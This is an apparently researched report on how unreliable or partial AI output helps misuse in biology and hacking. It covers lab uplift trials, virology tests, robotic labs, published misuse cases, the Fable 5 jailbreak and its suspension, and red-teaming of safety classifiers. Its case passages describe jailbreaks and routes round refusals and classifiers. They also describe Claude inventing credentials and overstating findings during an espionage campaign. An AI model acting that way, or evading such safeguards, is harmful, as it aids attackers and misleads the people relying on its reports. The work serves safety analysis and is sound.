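Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, drew five lessons from it in an essay for METR. The first is that such trials can't keep up with AI companies. A company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out while the trial was running. He proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check whether quicker written tests still predict what people can do. In the meantime, a company could tighten a model's safeguards if a trial produced worrying results, but this wouldn't work for a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

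A shortage of staff who can run such a trial is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, while Righetti puts the cost of two leading sets of written biology questions at $0.4 million and $2.9 million.

His third lesson is that other threats will need trials that are much harder to design, especially those involving experts. The fourth is that a trial can mislead in either direction. Participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well (40% of the model group never uploaded an image), and other companies may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. Both would make the measured effect smaller than the real one. Finally, he argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because good classifiers take months to develop.

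So researchers who measure laboratory uplift face the same slow, expensive tests as someone working from a leak. Heelan's agents solved their hardest scenario in about three hours, and anyone with a few hundred dollars can repeat that kind of experiment when a new model comes out. Evidence about code can therefore stay fairly current, while the best evidence about laboratory work describes models more than a year old.

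### Are novices the right people to study?

Some critics think these trials study the wrong people. A trained biologist can spot a wrong answer before acting on it, and can learn more from a failed experiment. Hong and colleagues make a similar point to explain why novices gained less than the models' written test scores would suggest. The errors in *BenchBench-Cloning* would stop a novice, but an experienced biologist would probably catch them. A partial leak that is useless to a beginner could be quite usable for someone with a few years of training.

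The Active Site data hint that ability matters a good deal. If success in cloning had been unrelated to success in virus production, about four people across the two groups would have completed the whole core sequence. Nine did, so the successes were concentrated in the same people. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a nonverbal reasoning test also had nearly twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture, about the same difference as having the models made. Prior experience in biology didn't change how much the models helped, but participants could have done at most two weeks of hands-on work beforehand, so their experience varied too little to show what training would do.

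In their essay *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that training also takes less time than people often assume. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks and learn to recognise common failures in weeks or months. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills, so a shortage of laboratory experience is weak protection. Their estimates fit the Active Site results better for cell culture, where eight weeks were enough for most people, than for cloning and virus production.

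Their list also includes diagnosis among the slowest skills to acquire, and a person needs it when a leak is partly wrong and the failures are hard to interpret. How much protection this gives depends on whether the attacker's failures are familiar or new, and the essay and its critics disagree about that.

Trained people may also gain less from a leak because they may already know what it contains or be able to find it in the literature. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it isn't helping as much in the laboratory. A trained person could therefore get little uplift from a leak and still be much more dangerous than a novice, with or without it.

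Only a trial with trained people could show which effect is larger, and nobody seems to have published one that involved laboratory work. Righetti explains that such a trial would be difficult because expert teams are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer oversight. Active Site thinks its method could be extended to PhD students and to chemical synthesis. There also seems to be no published laboratory trial of uplift in chemical synthesis.

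## Desk studies and automated laboratories

Some novices in the Active Site trial spent weeks on plans that a specialist could have rejected without testing them. An AI model could reduce this wasted work by spotting the fault before anyone tests the plan, or by explaining it after one failed attempt. Robots could also make the tests faster and cheaper.

### What advice could save

Even unreliable advice can save a lot of time when tests are slow. As an invented example, suppose that one fragment in five is correct, that each laboratory test takes a month and gives a clear result, and that the person has an unlimited supply of fragments. Finding a correct one then takes five months on average. If they first ask a model about each fragment, and it classifies both correct and incorrect ones accurately 80% of the time, half the fragments it labels correct will be correct, so the search takes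 two months on average. With code that takes a minute to test, the same advice saves three minutes.

Using a model to judge the fragments saves less time if it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote them. If it approves 60% of the wrong fragments instead of 20%, only a quarter of the approved ones are right, and the search takes four months. A person with a partial leak may also have only a few fragments to choose from. If all of them are wrong, knowing that saves some work but doesn't supply a right one.

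### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure practical knowledge of this kind. According to SecureBio, its 322 questions focus on troubleshooting laboratory experiments. They cover methods with both legitimate and harmful uses and leave out overtly hazardous material. Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and the person or model must pick out all the true ones. Random guessing would answer one in 16 questions correctly with four statements and one in 1,024 with ten.

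About three dozen leading virologists took parts of the test, according to *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026). They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of them, even on questions in their own specialities. Newer models have since scored higher. The scores for novices come from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

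| Who answered | VCT score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Experts without AI | 22.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Novices with models from mid-2025 | 27.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 alone (April 2026) | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 alone (September 2026) | 58% | Anthropic |

GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test. The share of statements judged correctly is higher than these scores, because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If every question had seven statements and mistakes were independent, a score of 58% would mean about 93% of statements were judged correctly, and a score of 22% would mean about 81%. Still, about four in ten of Mythos 5.1's answers contained at least one mistake. SecureBio reports that models' scores in biology are still rising overall, but Anthropic's Mythos models have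 stayed between 56% and 59% on the VCT since April.

### From a written question to a failed experiment

A model that scores high on the VCT may be worse at diagnosing failures for someone at the bench. The question writers had already selected the relevant facts and listed the possible answers, which the student with the dead cell culture has to do alone. The student may not have noted which batch of liquid they used, or may describe the cells as unhealthy where a specialist would have noticed an odd shape. If a model could diagnose 58% of fully described failures, and the student left out the decisive detail half the time, it would diagnose only about 29% of the student's failures, unless it asked for the detail or guessed well.

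A diagnosis is also only a hypothesis until someone tests it, and the student has to wait another week to see whether the suggested change worked. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio's Cai calls the VCT limited because it measures only single-turn conversations, whereas laboratory troubleshooting usually takes several turns with an experiment between them.

Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit from models on the core laboratory sequence, and they too warn that written tests may overestimate how much models help people in the laboratory. Righetti therefore has good reason to define his threshold for an AI laboratory coach by what people achieve in a randomised laboratory trial.

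Written advice can still prevent some failures entirely. A model that reliably identified the wrong cloning plans in the Active Site trial would have saved people weeks, even if it had no information about their technique.

### Novices at a desk

Zhang and colleagues studied how much of a model's knowledge novices can use. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written biology questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus several leading models. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer design and programming tasks, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

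Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is higher because it is an odds ratio. On the VCT and a similar test about human pathogens, novices with models outscored experts without them. The experts still scored higher on general molecular biology methods, by 32.5% to 25.3%.

Models made no clear difference on one task where everyone received the key published paper. Novices scored 53% with models and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper removed the need to search for it, which is where models might have helped. An omission from the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable, but it fits the idea that a leak helps someone less if they already have the right source.

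Models working alone usually outscored the novices who used them, so the novices lost some of the benefit when they chose what to ask and which answers to keep. The novices were also overconfident. When those with models said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for those without. Such overconfidence lowers a score in a desk study, but in a laboratory it can lead someone to spend weeks on a bad plan.

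Most novices tried to check the models' answers. Responses written with models corrected major errors more often, by an estimated 37 percentage points (confidence interval 6 to 67), but another AI model judged what counted as a correction.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a plausible wrong answer may deter a misuser better than a refusal, because a refusal prompts people to look elsewhere while a wrong answer wastes their effort. This works only where testing is slow, and a wrong answer would do just as much damage to an honest researcher whom the model misclassified as a misuser.

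### Plans that biologists wrote with a model

Developers also test whether their models help trained biologists, and publish the results in system cards, the safety documents released with new models. In April 2026, Anthropic described a trial with Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, already published virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

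*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that every protocol still contained critical errors, and the system card confirms this. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used the older Opus 4.6. The best protocol had two. Five protocols that Mythos Preview wrote without a human participant averaged 4.0.

An average of 4.3 errors across 18 critical points means that people got each point right about 76% of the time. If errors were independent, fewer than one protocol in a hundred would be error-free. Anthropic would regard an average below 1.8 errors as notable, and at that rate about 15% of protocols would be error-free. The share of error-free protocols can therefore stay close to zero while models improve a good deal, then rise quickly.

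A failure is also harder to interpret when the protocol contains several errors. If any one of four errors can ruin the result, a person who can check only the final product will see no improvement after correcting three of them. The graders could find the errors by reading, but they had a detailed marking scheme. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would leave a significant gap, because experts also find the procedure difficult.

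Anthropic next ran a harmless exercise on protecting a crop from disease, in which two of three teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 outscored all three teams that included specialists. The teams had 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. In a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, the teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had them. Both exercises scored written plans, so the results show that a model can replace much of a specialist's knowledge on paper.

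Plans for causing harm were worse. Anthropic reported in June that five three-person teams of non-experts used Mythos 5, and none produced a plan without critical gaps. Reviewers found that the model underestimated how failures compound over laboratory steps. It also tended to start with optimistic plans that it later had to revise or retract.

Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley similarly argues in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. One of Anthropic's reviewers wondered whether Mythos Preview seemed most helpful on unfamiliar topics partly because people couldn't see its mistakes there. Advice can therefore replace more tests for a trained person than for a novice, although the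 novice has more errors to find.

Chemists found a similar gap between the plans and what worked in practice. They rated Mythos 5's help at or near specialist level, higher than the biologists did, but the plans still ran into physical and scale-up problems that the model couldn't resolve. Its answers also presented looked-up and invented quantities with the same confidence, so someone had to recalculate each one to tell them apart. A trained chemist can do that easily at a desk, but a novice may not know how.

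These panels are small and their members don't always agree. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third scored it zero. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, encourages Anthropic to run larger trials with people and to have others assess the risk independently.

### GPT-5 and a cloning reaction

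In late 2025, OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio tested whether GPT-5 could improve a laboratory procedure by learning from real results (OpenAI, *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab*, 2025). The researchers chose a harmless, standard procedure for joining pieces of DNA and copying the product in bacteria, and set the goal of getting more correct copies from the same amount of DNA. GPT-5 proposed changes, and scientists carried them out, counted the bacterial colonies and gave it the counts. The final version produced 79 times as many verified copies as the standard one.

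OpenAI explains that the task suited a model because the joining reaction uses controlled ingredients instead of living cells, has one quantity to increase, and takes only a day or two per cycle. The procedure also worked before GPT-5 changed anything, so even a poor suggestion produced a number the model could compare with others. A person trying to get a faulty protocol to work at all may get zero every time.

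Most of the gain came from a single round of testing. GPT-5 made 13 suggestions for the step in which bacteria take up the DNA, and the best one improved that step 36-fold. GPT-5 didn't have to diagnose any failures there, because the scientists could try all 13 and keep the best. The joining reaction improved 2.6-fold over five rounds and 44 variations.

The scientists at first took only one quick measurement of each variation. When they retested the eight best joining reactions, many showed smaller effects. Picking the highest of many noisy results favours results that were high by chance, which is another source of false passes.

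The researchers also tested a robot that carried out laboratory work from plain-English instructions. The relative improvement from an early GPT-5 version of the procedure over the standard one was nearly the same when the robot did the work as when people did, but the robot produced only about a tenth as many colonies.

### 36,000 mixtures in a robotic laboratory

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger project, in which they connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory, a robotic laboratory that people operate remotely through software. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes the companies' effort to make proteins more cheaply without growing living cells. GPT-5 chose the mixtures of ingredients, robots prepared them, and instruments measured how much of a standard fluorescent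 protein each one produced. The laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures over six months. The cost fell by 40%, from $698 a gram, the best published result, to $422.

This task also suits automation because the result is a single number, cost per gram, the ingredients are mostly standard liquids, and a bad mixture wastes a few drops and harms nobody. Before each experiment, software checked that the robots could carry it out. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) explains that this excluded experiments that look plausible in writing but wouldn't work in a robotic laboratory. Of the 480 plates of mixtures in the main experiment, only two had fundamental design flaws.

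The robots let GPT-5 run more tests at once but didn't make each test much quicker. They processed an average of roughly 200 mixtures a day, but each mixture generally needed 20 hours to react, and GPT-5 completed only six rounds in six months. A robotic laboratory therefore helps most when someone has thousands of independent ideas to try.

People still did much of the troubleshooting. GPT-5 noted early on that identical mixtures were giving very different results, but Ginkgo's staff tested the ingredients by hand and changed some to make the measurements more consistent. They also wrote all the robots' instructions and loaded the materials. Halfway through, the researchers improved two main ingredients and gave GPT-5 internet access, more data and the paper describing the previous record. Performance jumped after these changes, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from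 GPT-5's own reasoning.

The best recipe also shows the limits of a cheap test. Its $422 result came from small tubes prepared by hand. In the robots' plates, it had the lowest yield of the six leading recipes, probably because less oxygen reaches the mixture there. Someone who relied only on the robots' measurements might have discarded it. When the team tried another of the recipes on twelve different proteins, they could detect only nine.

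### What reaches someone without a laboratory

A person with a partial leak can get advice much more easily than access to a robotic laboratory. Almost 90% of the novices who had models in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no indication of difficulty with the safeguards. Troubleshooting questions are also hard to block, because ordinary researchers ask them too. Refusals can also leak information, as SecureBio found when it tested early versions of GPT-5.5 with the biological content filter off. The model sometimes declined a request but still gave part of the answer.

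But advice on a failed experiment is useful only after someone has run the experiment, and they may need more after every failure. Safeguards that block most long conversations would therefore remove much of the advice's benefit, even if they let through an occasional answer.

Neither robotic demonstration resembles the situation of a misuser with a partial leak. The GPT-5 demonstration had trained staff, reliable measurements and a legitimate supply of materials. It also improved a known procedure, while the misuser may first have to get an incomplete one to work. A misuser who hired a cloud laboratory would not need to buy robots, but the company's staff might see what they were trying to do. Ginkgo's staff, for example, would have had several chances to notice a suspicious order.

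The software in that project checked whether an experiment could run. A laboratory that wants to prevent misuse also has to know who its customers are and what their experiments are for. There doesn't seem to be a public survey of how many automated laboratories checked this in 2026, or how strictly. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, published by the research organisation GovAI that April, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black call for governments to invest in stronger physical safeguards, such as mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They argue that DNA screening and cloud laboratory oversight are harder to get around with AI than software safeguards, because they apply when a digital design becomes a physical object.

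Better automation could weaken the informal protection staff provide. The robot in the cloning project already accepted instructions in plain English. GPT-5.5 beat the median expert on a set of SecureBio tasks that includes writing code for a laboratory robot. Cai reports that SecureBio has confirmed some AI-written protocols in a laboratory. If fewer people see an order before a robot carries it out, laboratories will have to rely more on formal screening.

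### Whether the gap is closing

Righetti and colleagues argue that AI coding agents are already lowering barriers in biology. These agents can operate specialised biological AI models, such as those that predict protein shapes, and could help people modify them or build new ones. An AI engineer with no biology background used a coding agent to undo a safeguard on a public biological model in one weekend, although Righetti and colleagues think this model adds little risk.

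Their argument matters for the cost of testing because part of the biological work becomes software work, where finding mistakes takes little time or money. An agent can compare many designs on a computer and discard most of them before anyone makes one. But the experiment took place entirely on computers. It showed that the agent could alter a biological model, but did not test whether the model's designs would work in a laboratory.

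Righetti and colleagues also think a shortage of laboratory data may be a strong bottleneck. They estimate that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, cost about $1 million to train, while the data behind it cost about $12 billion and took decades to collect. The model could make quick predictions because other people had already done the slow experiments. AI can greatly reduce the work of finding errors where such data exist, but elsewhere someone has to do the experiments first. It is uncertain how much new data the most harmful uses would require, so Righetti and colleagues want to restrict access to the most dangerous datasets.

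Smith and colleagues expect robotic laboratories to increasingly replace traditional laboratory work within a few years. But NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes the current gap between what AI can do on a computer and what it can carry out in a laboratory as a significant constraint. OpenAI acknowledges that the Ginkgo project needed human oversight and that practical laboratory details still require experienced operators. Automation also doesn't remove the cost of materials. Smith and colleagues note that reagents and other supplies, not staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in an automated laboratory.

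## What happened when flawed or partial output reached real users

Most people in these studies had no reason to hide what they were doing. Records of real misuse are less complete, because an AI company sees what people ask its model but usually not what they do with the answers, and it chooses which cases to publish. These records still show how attackers coped with unreliable output.

### The campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025

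In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself.

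Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It reported login credentials that didn't work and presented public information as critical discoveries. The operators therefore had to check every finding, which Anthropic considers a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic doesn't give the number of false findings or the time operators spent on them, but two examples in its report roughly show the human effort. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a vulnerability, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting stolen data, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. If the shorter reviews went with the shorter tasks, the operator spent two or three minutes for each hour Claude worked.

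The reviews could be short because Claude did much of the testing. It tried stolen credentials on the victims' systems and checked whether its exploits had worked. An invented password is easy to spot because the login fails, but these tests ran on live networks, where a failed login can alert a defender. The campaign also generated heavy, sustained activity on Anthropic's side, which the company says eventually triggered detection. It is unknown how many of the intrusions failed because of Claude's mistakes.

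### Later attackers automated the checking

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several of the groups involved had built checking into their automated work.

A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search security products for vulnerabilities, write exploits and test them on copies of the products in its lab until one worked. One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month. A Russian-speaking criminal's agents retested each finding and reported only those that gave working access.

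A Russian espionage group tested its malware against security products. If a product detected the malware, AI agents rebuilt it until the product no longer did. The group could examine the defenders' software without entering the victim's network, so it replaced part of the live testing that Heelan described with offline testing.

People still chose the targets and reviewed the results. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a human directed every step of several of the most serious attacks. In a separate study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates the most dangerous users from the rest. This fits the experiments with automatic checks, in which the surrounding software greatly affected what a model could do.

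In some of these cases, safeguards blocked some harmful requests but let others through. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user but was less consistent in later sessions, and the user still built working surveillance tools with its help. A high refusal rate is weak protection if the user can assemble and test the partial output they do get.

In another case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group could test the software cheaply in simulation, but eventually it had to run a more expensive test by launching a rocket. The launch appears to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. Anthropic banned the accounts and has no evidence that the group produced an operational weapon, although the group had already built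 simulation tools that don't depend on Claude. Like a laboratory worker after a failed experiment, the group needed more help after the launch, so cutting off its access then could still be valuable.

Anthropic selected these cases as notable and says they aren't typical. It doesn't report how often the models were wrong, so we can't tell from the cases whether newer models made fewer mistakes or the attackers caught more of them.

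### False reports and who pays to check them

The attackers had to check Claude's output themselves because they needed it to work, but people who send vulnerability reports can leave the checking to the software maintainers who receive them.

As an invented example, suppose a model takes a minute to write a report, a maintainer takes an hour to check it, and one report in twenty describes a real vulnerability. For each real vulnerability, the sender spends 20 minutes and the maintainers spend 20 hours. If the sender receives a reward for the real one and faces no penalty for the other nineteen, the sender has little reason to check any of them before submitting.

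*The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* describes a flood of unchecked AI reports in 2025 that roughly followed this pattern, and says many open-source developers publicly objected to it. The essay estimates that a first pass over an average project produces hundreds of mostly incomplete reports, and that only a few confirmed crashes remain after other agents test them by running the software and trying to reproduce each problem. These are one practitioner's rough figures, and they don't show how many of the reports maintainers now receive were tested this way.

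When agents test their own findings, the sender does the checking again, with little effort. Maintainers receive better reports but still have to judge how serious each one is and write a fix. In July 2026, the White House launched a clearinghouse to validate findings and prioritize fixes, as Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, noted. Attackers can also use agents to test their findings, and keep the results instead of reporting them.

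### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models after a partial leak that, by the company's account, disclosed very little.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

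On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models. Late that afternoon, the Commerce Department imposed export controls requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that night.

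Two weeks of talks followed. On June 26, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and public access to Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests than before.

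### What the two sides said

The government has made only part of its reasoning public. Officials told reporters that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The National Security Agency also believed that someone could remove Fable 5's safeguards, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026). An official told Axios that other companies' models didn't raise the same concern because none exceeded Mythos's level.

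Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to the company told FOX Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything and that officials had given it no details. In July, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told a congressional committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). The government doesn't seem to have published that evaluation.

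Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the day of the order, called the jailbreak narrow. It said the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. In Anthropic's later tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

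Anthropic had also shown the Amazon research to Moussouris, who has helped write international standards for reporting vulnerabilities. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used software with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. She considered the model's behaviour ordinary defensive work and argued that removing it would make the model worse at fixing software. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris complained that its tighter safeguards were still holding defenders back.

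*100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals, led by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. They argued that it took the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. According to SC Media, the letter described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Moussouris, who also signed, said her co-signers hadn't read the research, and believed she was the only outside expert who had. The letter therefore shows what many specialists thought of the policy, but it shouldn't be counted as 100 independent reviews of the leak.

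### What one cyber fragment was worth

If Anthropic's comparison is right, the leaked answers gave an attacker almost no uplift, because anyone who wanted the same demonstration could have got it from a weaker model. Easy testing makes a flawed fragment more usable, but it does the same for every substitute, so the fragment saves an attacker at most the effort of getting a working one elsewhere.

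By the earlier formula for the cost of a working fragment, (g + t) / p, a leak saves more money in fields where testing is expensive. Suppose a fragment costs $1 to obtain from any model, a weak model is right one time in five, and a leak from a strong model is always right. With a $1 test, a working fragment costs $10 from the weak model and $2 from the leak, so the leak saves $8. With a $5,000 test, the costs are $25,005 and $5,001, and the leak saves $20,004. A weaker model that can eventually produce the right answer is therefore a good substitute for the leak only where testing is cheap.

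That proviso matters for Fable 5 because the vulnerabilities in the Amazon research were apparently easy enough for much weaker models, so they couldn't show what the same jailbreak would yield on a hard target. A jailbreak that released Mythos 5's ability to develop difficult exploits would be very valuable. Anthropic's comparison was about the answers the jailbreak had produced, not the officials' reported concern about what else it could unlock.

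Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models and got answers only to borderline requests, which its safeguards block as a precaution. Moussouris's account supports this, although Anthropic chose her as a reviewer and both opposed the order. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's account of how useful the leaked answers were, but there is much less evidence about what else the jailbreak could have exposed. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging the severity of jailbreaks.

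Fast testing also made the leak easier to assess. Anthropic could say on the day of the order that other models found the same vulnerabilities, because it could run those models and check. For a leaked laboratory protocol, comparing the models' written answers would be just as quick, but testing which protocols worked could take months in the laboratory. Officials would probably have to decide what to do about a biological leak before they had those results.

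### Biological and chemical cases

Anthropic's September report also contains five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes no other company had published such evidence about its own platform. The people involved were all working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm.

In the first case, a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. The requests came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform's developer responded by using a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, and Claude later helped edit some of the project's research papers and other outputs.

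In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about a project on another dangerous virus. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used two of the weakest models, which lacked them. Anthropic judges that the models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

Both cases show that a strong model's refusal may not end a project, because the user can ask another model. But the other model may be worse, and the calculation above suggests that using a worse model hinders a biologist more than a programmer. Anthropic's estimate for the second case is consistent with that, though it is based on reading the conversations, not on measuring laboratory results.

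Claude gave more substantial help in the other three cases. In one, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour, including the hypothesis and experimental design. In the remaining two, Claude helped users design toxins computationally, mostly for stated medical purposes. The classifiers let most of this work through because they target known weapons and help for novices, and because the same research can lead to medicines. None of the five accounts describes an experiment that succeeded because of Claude's advice.

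The public record on chemical weapons is even thinner. Anthropic's report doesn't include them among its seven kinds of misuse, although the toxin cases come close because the biological and chemical weapons treaties both cover toxins. There doesn't seem to be a comparable published account of someone using AI to try to make a chemical weapon.

### Why few known cases prove little

The small number of cases might mean that AI gives would-be attackers little useful help in these fields, but few cases would also be expected if attempts are rare and usually stay hidden. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is normally one serious attempt a year worldwide, that AI may have doubled this to two, and that one attempt in ten becomes public. The chance of seeing no public case in two years is then 82% without the doubling and 67% with it. Someone who initially thought a doubling was as likely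 as not should still put its chance at 45% after two years without a public case.

The difference in testing speed also affects what gets recorded. In a cyber campaign, the model may carry out the attack itself, so the company can see the attempts, the failures and sometimes the stolen data. The company can't see what happens in a laboratory project once the bench work begins. The work may also be so slow that an attempt begun with a 2026 model has not yet succeeded or failed. Anthropic learned of the failed rocket launch only because the group came back for help.

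Skilled users can hide their purpose too, because much of the relevant biology has legitimate uses. Anthropic points out that many scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme didn't know its aim, so even an honest user's stated purpose may not reveal what the work is for.

The published cases are weak evidence that AI has brought a biological attack closer. Anthropic says they don't show an imminent threat, and it picked them from a much larger body of ordinary research. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were civilian science, though some had notable potential for harm.

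## How developers' rules treat partial leaks

Developers have to decide which leaks to prevent without knowing who will try to use them, so their rules depend on assumptions about what a person can do with an incomplete or unreliable answer. Anthropic has published many of its assumptions, which differ a good deal between weapons and hacking.

### Long chains of help

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against help with biological, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction. It added them as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic defined their aim narrowly, as stopping the model from assisting with long weapons projects in ways that add to what people can already do without AI. That aim excluded single pieces of commonly available information, such as a chemical formula, and jailbreaks that work on only some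 questions.

The reasoning appears in an earlier Anthropic paper, *Constitutional Classifiers*, in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue that a non-expert gets significant uplift only under three conditions. The answers must be reliable, because a non-expert usually can't verify them. The model must help with the vast majority of the questions the person needs guidance on, and its help must be detailed and specific. A universal jailbreak can meet all three conditions, but a partial leak usually fails at least one.

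A rule that requires reliable answers assumes that users can't easily test them. Someone who can test each answer in a minute can use a model that is right one time in five. The assumption fits laboratory work much better. The Active Site trial supports it there, since about half of the people who requested cloning materials ended the trial with a plan that could never have worked.

The condition that a jailbreak must answer most questions in a field is harder to defend as a general rule. It fits a beginner who needs guidance at every step, but a trained biologist may be stuck on only two or three questions. A jailbreak that fails on most questions in the field could still answer those.

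### Grading leaks by their detail

Sharma and colleagues tested an early version of the classifiers by paying people to attack it. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that extracted answers to ten dangerous questions. An AI grader compared each answer with a list of points that an unguarded model typically made. The researchers counted successes at two levels, half the unguarded model's average score and roughly the full score.

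None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, even when answers needed only half the detail to count, and only nine succeeded on more than six. When answers needed full detail, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports. One report had seemed to answer all ten, but a software error had let participants read up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier flagged it. Anthropic has since said that a bounty programme on its first classifiers did find one universal jailbreak.

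The participants extracted more as a group than any of them did alone. At half detail, the hardest question had four successful reports and the easiest had more than thirty, so the group could have pooled its results to answer all ten questions.

Detail is also an imperfect measure of how useful a leak is. The grader gave higher scores to answers that resembled an unguarded model's, so an answer could have gained marks by repeating a mistake that the unguarded model often made. Some participants raised their scores with very long answers that covered many points. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less helpful than their scores suggest, because a recipient would have to pick out the useful parts.

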